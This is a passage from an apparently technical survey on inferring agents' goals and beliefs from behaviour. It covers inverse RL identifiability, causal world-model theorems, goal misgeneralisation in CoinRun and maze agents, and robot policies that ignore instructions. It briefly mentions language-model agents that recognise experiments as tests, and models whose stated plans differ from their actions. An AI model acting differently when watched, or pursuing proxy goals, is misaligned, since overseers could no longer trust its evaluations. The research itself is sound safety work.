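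In a maze, the experimenter can vary distance instead of offering a gamble. With a discount factor of 0.8, ten extra steps reduce the value of the main reward from 10 to 10 × 0.8¹⁰ = 1.07, and eleven reduce it to 0.86. The agent should prefer a square worth 1 only when the main reward is at least eleven steps further away. An experimenter who knows the discount factor can compare the two rewards by finding the distance at which the agent switches from one to the other.

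Amin and Singh chose each new maze with a *greedy* rule, which picks the maze that would eliminate the most candidate rewards if the agent gave its least informative response. They prove that the rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. Their program approximated the rule by comparing ten randomly generated mazes in each round.

They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to match the better random method's result after 25. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no more information.

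### Separating present rewards from future ones

An agent that always picks the better option reveals which one it prefers but not by how much. The experimenter can learn more from an agent that sometimes picks the worse option, if it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected long-run value and λ is a known number that sets how random the agent's choices are.

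Even if the experimenter knows the exact probability of every action, one environment isn't enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and v assigns a number to every state. v can be any such function because the agent's choices depend on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the rewards that follow. An environment with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

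*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this limit in 2002 for economic models of repeated choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

A second environment can separate the two parts. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, each leading to a room where it collects one reward and the episode ends. If λ is 1, the log odds that it picks the left door are D + γF, where D is how much more it likes using the left door and F is how much more rewarding the left room is. In an environment with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the robot goes left 73.1% of the time, so D + 0.9F = 1. In a second environment with a discount factor of 0.5, it goes left 64.6% of the time, so D + 0.5F = 0.6. Solving the two equations gives F = 1 and D = 0.1.

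An experimenter can seldom change an agent's patience, but can imitate the change by giving the episode a 44% chance of ending before the robot reaches the room. This lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.5. The experimenter could also let a coin toss decide which room the robot ends up in, whichever door it uses. F then no longer affects its choice, and the robot goes left 52.5% of the time because of D alone. Kenton and colleagues use a similar intervention to find terminal edges.

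Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with different discount factors or dynamics are generally enough to identify the reward function, except for an added constant. The environments must differ enough that any other change to the rewards would alter the agent's behavior in at least one of them. Small differences between the environments also magnify measurement errors. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the measured log-odds would change the estimate of F by 1, which is as large as F.

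Using two environments instead of 24 requires a strong assumption about why the agent makes mistakes. For the parcel robot's 2% rate of wheel slips, the formula would give a difference in value of log 49 = 3.9 between the bays, however much the robot cared about the parcel.

### Choosing informative environments

Recent work confirms that some environments are much more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a larger set of possible rewards than the other. A reward learned only in that layout can fail when the agent moves to the other, whereas a reward learned in the more informative layout works in both.

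*CRED* (2026) applies the idea to learning what a person wants. In each round, a robot selects an environment, generates two paths through it and asks the person which they prefer. The same path may cross different terrain in different environments, so the robot can select an environment that makes the person choose between the features the robot is least sure about.

An experimenter who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the exact reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments will carry over to others if their transition matrices are linearly independent, even if it isn't fully identified.

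### The maximiser and its mirror image

All these methods assume something about how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

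They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long: take the planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Here are four explanations of the robot in the flat:

| Planner | Bedroom | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises reward | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| minimises reward | 0 | −0.7 | −1 |
| maximises reward, but overrates the hall by 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
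| follows a fixed rulebook and ignores reward | anything | anything | anything |

If the rulebook covers every situation, all four robots make the same choices in every environment. Extra gambles exposed the pessimistic robot, but no change of environment can tell these four apart. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score can't separate the first two either, because a utility function and its negative always receive the same score.

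Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Turning the maximiser into the minimiser takes two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. The rulebook explanation is also close to the shortest possible, because any explanation has to reproduce the policy.

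They further argue that a sensible account of a human would be longer than these trivial ones because it has to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap, because a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. Choosing the simplest account would then rule out the rulebook, but not the sensible account's mirror image.

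### Where the missing assumption could come from

How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Any of the four explanations will do for predicting the robot, because they all give the same predictions in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that infer what people want in order to help them. Suppose such a helper can leave the robot in the hall, move it to another room or give it a 60% chance of the kitchen. Under one of the first two explanations the robot is better off in the kitchen, and under the other it is better off in the bedroom. If the kitchen is available only through the gamble, a helper that believes the first explanation will leave the robot in the hall, while one that believes the third will choose the gamble.

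Prediction needs an assumption too, because nobody can test every environment. After 24 environments, an experimenter still has to assume that the agent's planner will work the same way in the next one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, make this assumption for similar environments. They point out that it doesn't exclude the minimiser, so they add one of two others:

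- **The agent is close to optimal.** This excludes the minimiser. It doesn't exclude a robot that slightly overrates the hall, so it narrows the range of possible rewards without settling on one.
- **The experimenter knows the agent's reward in some tasks.** They can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the reward in others.

Shah and colleagues tried both on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But they had to represent the planner with a neural network, and the harm from the network's inaccuracies outweighed this benefit. They concluded that researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

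The reward used to train an AI agent may differ from the agent's goal, so it can't be assumed to be the known reward. An experimenter who made this assumption about the lamp robot would wrongly conclude that it wanted parcels and had a strange bias towards lamps.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings could supply some of the missing evidence. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but Alice estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

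An experimenter could also show Bob's cards to Alice and see whether she still calls. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume that people act sensibly on what they know. An experimenter who reads her algorithm instead must know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance.

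## What does behaviour reveal about an agent's beliefs and its actions in new environments?

We can predict an agent's actions from its goal only if we also know what it believes those actions will lead to. If someone locks the door between the hall and the kitchen, a cleaning robot that wants to reach its charger will still set off through the hall unless its world model includes the lock. In theory, an experimenter who sees the agent's choices in enough different situations can reconstruct much of its world model. Its choices in a single environment reveal far less, and are often not enough to predict its actions in a new one.

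### Finding the point where an agent switches

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the basic method with an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores by curing the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. At some probability of that variable, both treatments have the same expected score, and an optimal agent switches between them. The switching point therefore gives information about how effective the agent believes each treatment is.

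In an invented example, treatment 1 cures only resistant infections, treatment 0 cures only ordinary ones, and the agent can't see which kind a patient has. The experimenter wants to find b, the share of infections the agent believes are resistant among patients who have all received antibiotics beforehand. In a simulated ward, the experimenter gives antibiotics to a share q of the patients, gives the rest an ordinary infection, and tells the agent so. The agent then believes that a share bq of the infections is resistant, so it should switch to treatment 0 when bq falls below one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then b = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

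The experimenter then repeats this with patients who have had no antibiotics. If the agent switches at q = 0.833, it believes the probability of resistance in this group is 0.6. It therefore acts as if antibiotics raise the rate of resistance from 60% to 80%, which is a causal belief and not just a correlation in its training data.

Richens and Everitt generalise the method in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider *local interventions*, which set a variable to a constant or transform its value without regard to the other variables, and random mixtures of them. If an agent chooses optimally under all of these, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. The theorem has four main conditions:

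- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function and which variables the environment contains.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent knows which change the experimenter has made.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing something else in the environment.

Exceptions require a finely tuned environment. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of outcomes, not their average, never affects the best decision, so the agent's choices can't reveal it. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the experimenter recovers an approximate model. The error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

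The last condition excludes most agents that act on the world. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls a sprinkler and scores points for a moist lawn. The system's decision affects its score by changing the lawn. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough both to recover the full causal model and to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

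The first condition causes the most trouble when the agent's goal is unknown. Suppose the agent values curing a resistant infection twice as much as curing an ordinary one. It would then switch when bq falls below one third, so a switch at q = 0.625 would imply a belief of 0.53 instead of 0.8. To deal with this, the experimenter can measure the agent's values first by setting the share of resistant infections directly, telling the agent what it is, and lowering it until the agent switches. An agent that values both cures equally switches at one half, while one that values the resistant cure twice as much switches at one third. Like the gambles used to measure rewards, this works only if the agent believes the stated odds and responds to them correctly.

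### Offering a choice of goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) change the agent's goal instead of its environment. Their method applies to agents that follow instructions. They have the agent choose between two goals that can't both be achieved.

Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The experimenter tells the robot to do one of two things:

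- flash a green light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- flash a red light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The colour of the light shows which goal the robot is attempting. The red goal has a 65% chance of success when k = 6, and the green goal has a 62% chance when k = 7, so a robot that always picks the more likely goal switches from red to green when k goes from 6 to 7. It would switch there only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, that range would be about 0.01 wide.

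The theorem covers agents that make mistakes. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The *depth* n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can pursue in sequence. An agent with failure rate δ has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of achieving any goal up to this depth. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state completely, and doesn't choose at random.

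For the door, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent with δ = 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 901. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the first agent's error could be nearly five times P, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about a rare accident.

If an agent's goals depend only on the next state, its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the true probabilities are.

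They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Two later papers change the conditions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. Randomising doesn't free an agent from having to learn about its environment, although the experimenter gets a less accurate estimate.
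- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent decides only from the current state and goal and is less than optimal, some sufficiently deep goal will defeat any fixed limit on its failure rate. They therefore certify the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For the door, with n = 10 and a failure rate of 5%, their formula guarantees an error of at most 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the earlier one.

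Lu and colleagues' procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can show that an agent understands a part of the world that the experimenter already understands, but it isn't designed to discover unknown beliefs.

The original theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains accurate information about the environment, whether or not the agent uses that information to plan, so it isn't strictly about beliefs either. To recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume consistency instead of competence, meaning that the agent has a world model and does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, including its mistakes. A robot that wrongly believed the door opened 40% of the time would change colour at a lower k. Without the assumption of consistency,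 an experimenter couldn't tell a mistaken belief from poor planning.

### What one environment leaves open

All these methods need the agent's choices in many situations. Bellot and colleagues instead ask how much an observer can predict from an agent's behaviour in one environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of the world and made the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can see it. A *belief* is any probability that follows from the agent's model.

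An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts what happens there after each of its possible decisions. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent that trained in the environment and tried every decision often enough. But grounding covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions, not what the agent expects to happen if someone else changes another variable.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. The AI is about to move to a clinic where a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. This table shows who recovers (✓) according to two possible world models:

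| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result, treatment 0 | Usual result, treatment 1 | Fixed at 1, model A, treatment 0 | Fixed at 1, model A, treatment 1 | Fixed at 1, model B, treatment 0 | Fixed at 1, model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| 2 | 0 | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| 3 | 0 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 4 | 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
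| 5 | 0 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models agree on everything that happens in the old clinic, so the AI could hold either one and still be grounded. In the new clinic, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. More data from the old clinic wouldn't distinguish between the models.

Bellot and colleagues measure the disagreement with the *preference gap*, which is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model of the new environment. The gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 is 0.6 in model A and −0.4 in model B. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the observer can rule out the second decision. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one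 remains.

To find the lowest possible gap, we separate the patients whose blood pressure is 1 anyway (types 1 and 4) from the rest. Fixing blood pressure at 1 doesn't change the results for types 1 and 4. The other 60% of patients could all recover or all fail to recover, depending on the model.

- Treatment 1 cures types 1 and 4, so its recovery rate in the new clinic is between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.
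- Treatment 0 cures only type 4 of these two, so its recovery rate is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer does learn something, because without any data both figures would be −1.

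### The general condition

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues extends this calculation to agents that observe something before they decide. If an intervention sets a variable to z, and the agent observes c, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

u_d s_d / (s_d + m_d) > (u_d* s_d* + m_d*) / (s_d* + m_d*).

The subscripts show which decision the agent took in the old environment. The terms have these meanings:

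- s_d is the share of cases in which the variable has the value z anyway and the agent observes c.
- u_d is the average utility in those cases. Multiplying it by s_d gives the utility that is certain to carry over.
- m_d is the share of cases in which the variable has some other value. The data say nothing about how these cases would respond to the intervention.

The first fraction is the worst case for d, in which the agent observes c in all the unknown cases and gets no utility from them. The second fraction is the best case for d*, in which the agent also observes c in all of them but gets full utility. If the medical AI observes nothing before choosing, both denominators equal 1, and subtracting the second fraction from the first gives the −0.4 and −0.8 calculated above.

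The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever it fails for every d, Bellot and colleagues can construct models that all fit the data, with d* best in some and not in others. Strong predictability requires a single decision d to satisfy the inequality against every alternative.

It is also hard to meet. If the agent observes nothing and its decision doesn't affect the variable, the observer can rule out a decision only if the variable already had its new value in more than half of the old cases. In the medical example that share is 40%, so no treatment results from the old clinic could have let the observer rule out a treatment. With the example's recovery rates at blood pressure 1 (100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0), the share would have to exceed two thirds.

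An agent's beliefs may also be slightly wrong about its old environment. Bellot and colleagues let the probabilities in the medical AI's model differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, and found lowest gaps of −0.55 and −0.88. They sampled the probabilities randomly, which can miss the worst case. The exact values are −0.6 and −0.9, because two of the relevant probabilities can each be 0.1 lower in the first case, but only one can in the second.

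Extra causal knowledge can determine which treatment the AI would choose in the new clinic. Suppose the AI knows that no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery rates of 100% and 50% would then hold for everyone in the new clinic, and the AI would choose treatment 1.

### Several environments and unspecified changes

An agent with experience of several environments is easier to predict. Suppose a new clinic will set every patient's blood pressure and diet to fixed values. In the old clinic, 40% of patients already have that blood pressure and 90% have that diet, independently of each other. Results carry over for the 36% who have both, which leaves each treatment's recovery rate in the new clinic uncertain by 0.64. If the AI also has experience of a clinic that sets only blood pressure to the new value, results carry over for 90% of patients and the uncertainty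 falls to 0.10.

The second theorem of Bellot and colleagues combines such evidence. Across all the environments, it takes the highest lower bound on the utility of one decision and the lowest upper bound on the utility of the other. They prove that the resulting bound on the gap between the two utilities is at least as tight as the one from the unaltered environment alone. The experimenter gains most by first fixing the variable that would otherwise rarely take its new value.

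If the agent knows that something about a variable will change but not how, the bounds disappear. For example, the medical AI may learn only that something about blood pressure will be different in the new clinic. It might expect every patient to have the opposite blood pressure from before. No result from the old clinic would then apply to the new one, and the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

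Partial information about the change restores part of the bound. Suppose the AI learns that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1. For those patients, the lower bounds on the two gaps are about −0.56 and −1. As the share approaches 100%, the bounds return to −0.4 and −0.8.

### Fairness, harm and proxy goals

Some of an agent's beliefs don't affect the behaviour an observer sees. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. They call a decision fair to members of a group if the agent expects that they would have had the same outcome as members of another group. Suppose an AI approves loans, and 70% of the approved applicants from one group benefit. The AI might expect that none of them, or all of them, would have benefited as members of the other group. Its *fairness gap* could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

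This range always has a width of 1 and includes 0. An observer with data from one environment can therefore never establish that an agent sees its decisions as unfair, or that it sees them as nearly fair. Someone could still check whether the AI treats the groups differently, for example by changing the group on an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

Experience in a second environment can narrow the range. Suppose the two groups are the same size and 80% of the approved applicants in the second group benefit. Suppose also that the AI is grounded in an environment where everyone belongs to the second group and 75% benefit. Its model must then imply that 70% of the first group would benefit in that environment, because (80% + 70%)/2 = 75%. The first group's actual rate is also 70%, so the AI's fairness gap is 0.

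Behaviour partly reveals an agent's beliefs about harm. Bellot and colleagues say a decision harms a patient if the patient would have recovered under a default decision but doesn't under the one the agent takes. Their published limits on expected harm can't be right as printed, because they imply certain harm when both treatments always work. They are the limits on the probability that a patient would recover under either treatment. If r is the recovery rate of the chosen treatment and r₀ that of the default, the expected harm must lie between max(0, r₀ − r) and min(r₀, 1 − r). In the old clinic, the AI could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms between none and 40% of patients. The true figure is 20%, all of type 3.

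So far, the observer has known what the agent wants. Suppose instead that the medical AI pursues its own proxy for health. The observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure are also healthy by the proxy.

- Treatment 1's guaranteed success falls from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- Treatment 0's ceiling rises from 0.8 to 1, because the proxy might also count patients as healthy when they haven't recovered.

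The lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and the lowest for treatment 0 is likewise 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both figures are −1.

Most of the loss for treatment 1 comes from knowing the link in only one direction. If the proxy also agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when patients don't recover, treatment 0's ceiling falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.82. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.36 − 0.82 = −0.46, close to the original −0.4. These calculations use only the link in the old clinic, so they allow for the proxy no longer matching recovery in the new one.

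### When the experimenter can run the agent

These limits apply to someone who has to predict an agent's choice before seeing it in the new environment. An experimenter who can put the medical AI in a simulated clinic, with everyone's blood pressure fixed at 1, can see which treatment it chooses without knowing its goal or assuming that it is grounded.

If the experimenter does know the AI's goal, the choice also reveals something about its beliefs. The data from the old clinic allow a gap between −0.4 and 0.8 in favour of treatment 1. If the AI chooses treatment 1, the gap can't be negative, which rules out model B. The experimenter could then mix in patients for whom treatment 0 is better by a known amount. The share of these patients at which the AI switches to treatment 0 would show how large the gap is.

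The limits remain important when nobody can build the new environment in advance, or when the simulation differs from it in a way that matters to the agent. For example, a simulated clinic with the right blood pressure but the wrong diet does not show the effect of diet. If the agent is a language model, the experimenter could also describe the new clinic and ask the model what it would do there. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because what a model says it would do may not match what it does.

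## What have environment experiments shown about trained agents?

Researchers have changed the environments of game-playing networks, robots and language-model agents, and have often found that the agent was following something its designers did not intend. In games and robotics, this usually happens because the intended goal and what the agent followed always went together during training. Language-model agents are harder to study, partly because they may recognise an experiment as a test.

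### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end. When the team placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

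An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate is a misleading measure of its interest in coins. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues used a similar control, measuring how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see.

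Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone inferring the agent's goal from those estimates would have expected it to stop there.

Three other experiments used mazes:

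- **Cheese:** The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the team moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- **Colour or shape:** An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- **Keys and chests:** The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

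The last result resembles the one from the gridworld agent that always fetched a key, but here the agent kept collecting keys even when doing so delayed its reward. This is better evidence that the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

More varied training helped agents learn the intended goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region, so no fixed amount of variety ensures the right goal.

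Langosco and colleagues also checked whether a test by Orseau and colleagues, which estimates whether behavior comes from an agent or a device, could distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. In a gridworld, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed, the probability was 0.07.

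### Testing explanations of Atari agents

A *saliency map* is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain what a game-playing agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested three explanations using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the game's state directly.

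In Amidar, an agent moves through passages while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps highlighted the on-screen score about as strongly as the agent's own position. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could have been using the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, reset it to zero at intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each change. The changes reduced the agent's reward to varying degrees, typically because it died early.

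The policy therefore depended on the displayed score, but the experiment doesn't show why. An unfamiliar number might confuse even a network that hadn't memorised a route. The saliency maps didn't help explain the dependence, because the score was about as salient whether the agent played well or badly.

The other two explanations were that a Breakout agent aims the ball at gaps in the bricks and that an Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap's saliency changed with its position. Moving enemies closer to the agent had almost no effect on their saliency. These results undermine the saliency maps as evidence, but the experimenters measured only saliency, not how the agents played, so the agents may still have aimed at gaps and avoided enemies.

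Atrey and colleagues also warn against *fat-hand* interventions, which accidentally change something relevant besides the intended variable, as when the warehouse worker switches the lamps while moving the parcel.

### Do robots follow the instruction or the scene?

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Many researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The best VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks.

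Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten policies. Averaging their results gives these falls in success rate, in percentage points:

| What changed | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot's starting posture | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
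| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The relatively small effect of rewording could mean that the policies understand language well or that they hardly use it. Deleting the instruction helps to tell which. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 98.4% of object-picking tasks with an instruction and 98.2% without one. In another group of tasks, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction shows what to do, deleting the instruction reduced its success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%. The policy had learned to use instructions where the training tasks required it.

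Fei and colleagues also found that this policy could pick objects without an instruction, but its performance dropped sharply only in long, multi-step tasks. Fang and colleagues found that it still completed 85% of such tasks without an instruction. The two teams may have used different versions of the policy.

A stronger test keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for LIBERO scenes. In each episode, they recorded whether the gripper touched the object in the new instruction, the object from the scene's original training task, or both.

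| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the original object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies might have been unable to handle the requested objects. To check, the team removed the original object from one group of scenes. The average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the completion rate rose from 20% to 40%. In many of the failures, then, the policy could do the new task but went to the familiar object instead. Some of the improvement could have another cause, because a policy that reaches for any object will also do better with fewer objects present.

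Other experiments suggest that the policies partly follow positions rather than objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that was told to pick up salad dressing. When the team removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced it with alphabet soup, the robot took the soup. These are individual examples, but the team also measured the effect of moving objects. Two policies failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 coped with displacements of up to about 0.4. Fei and colleagues likewise found that several policies tolerated extra objects much better than a displaced target.

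Results from later in 2026 are mixed:

- *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes and found that it could use a new instruction to find a different target. But if one object stood out or was the only feasible choice, the policy might take the same action whether the instruction was specific, vague, empty or about an absent object.
- *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested several policies in simulation and on real robots. When the instruction named a different visible object, all of them still mostly picked up the original one.
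- *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives success rates for a policy called GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of each disturbance. Paraphrasing the instruction left the rate at 61% to 62%, but typing errors reduced it from 61% to 42.5%. The policy therefore does respond to the text, even though paraphrases don't affect it.

### Robots that predict video

A *world-action model* builds a robot policy on a network that has already learned something about how scenes change by being trained to predict video. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that one such model, Cosmos-Policy, succeeded in 82.2% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT in the original LIBERO-Plus study. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had raised the best result in its comparison to 87.8%, although changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

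Video training seems to help, but it isn't the only way to make a policy robust. *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports 80.9% for a model with video pretraining and 45.5% for one without it, though the two models also differ in other ways. In the ΔWAM comparison, an ordinary VLA, π0.5, was only 2.1 points behind the best model. Zhang and colleagues note that VLAs typically need extensive and varied robot data to match world-action models, which are at least 4.8 times slower than π0.5 at each step.

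These scores are evidence about ability rather than goals. LIBERO-Plus changes the circumstances of a task but not its target, so a policy that has memorised which object to pick up in each scene can do well without reading the instruction. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 usually went for the wrong object. *Encoded but Not in Control* included world-action models, which had the same problem. Similarly, a CoinRun agent would pass any test that changed the obstacles but left the coin at the end.

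There are partial remedies. Fei and colleagues trained a policy on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting postures only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Fang and colleagues instead strengthened the influence of the instruction without retraining the VLA. They calculated one action with the instruction and one without it, and used

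action = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect. When a separately trained model supplied a_without, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of episodes instead of 30.8%, and completed 21.7% of the new tasks instead of 13.2%.

### Ability and willingness in language models

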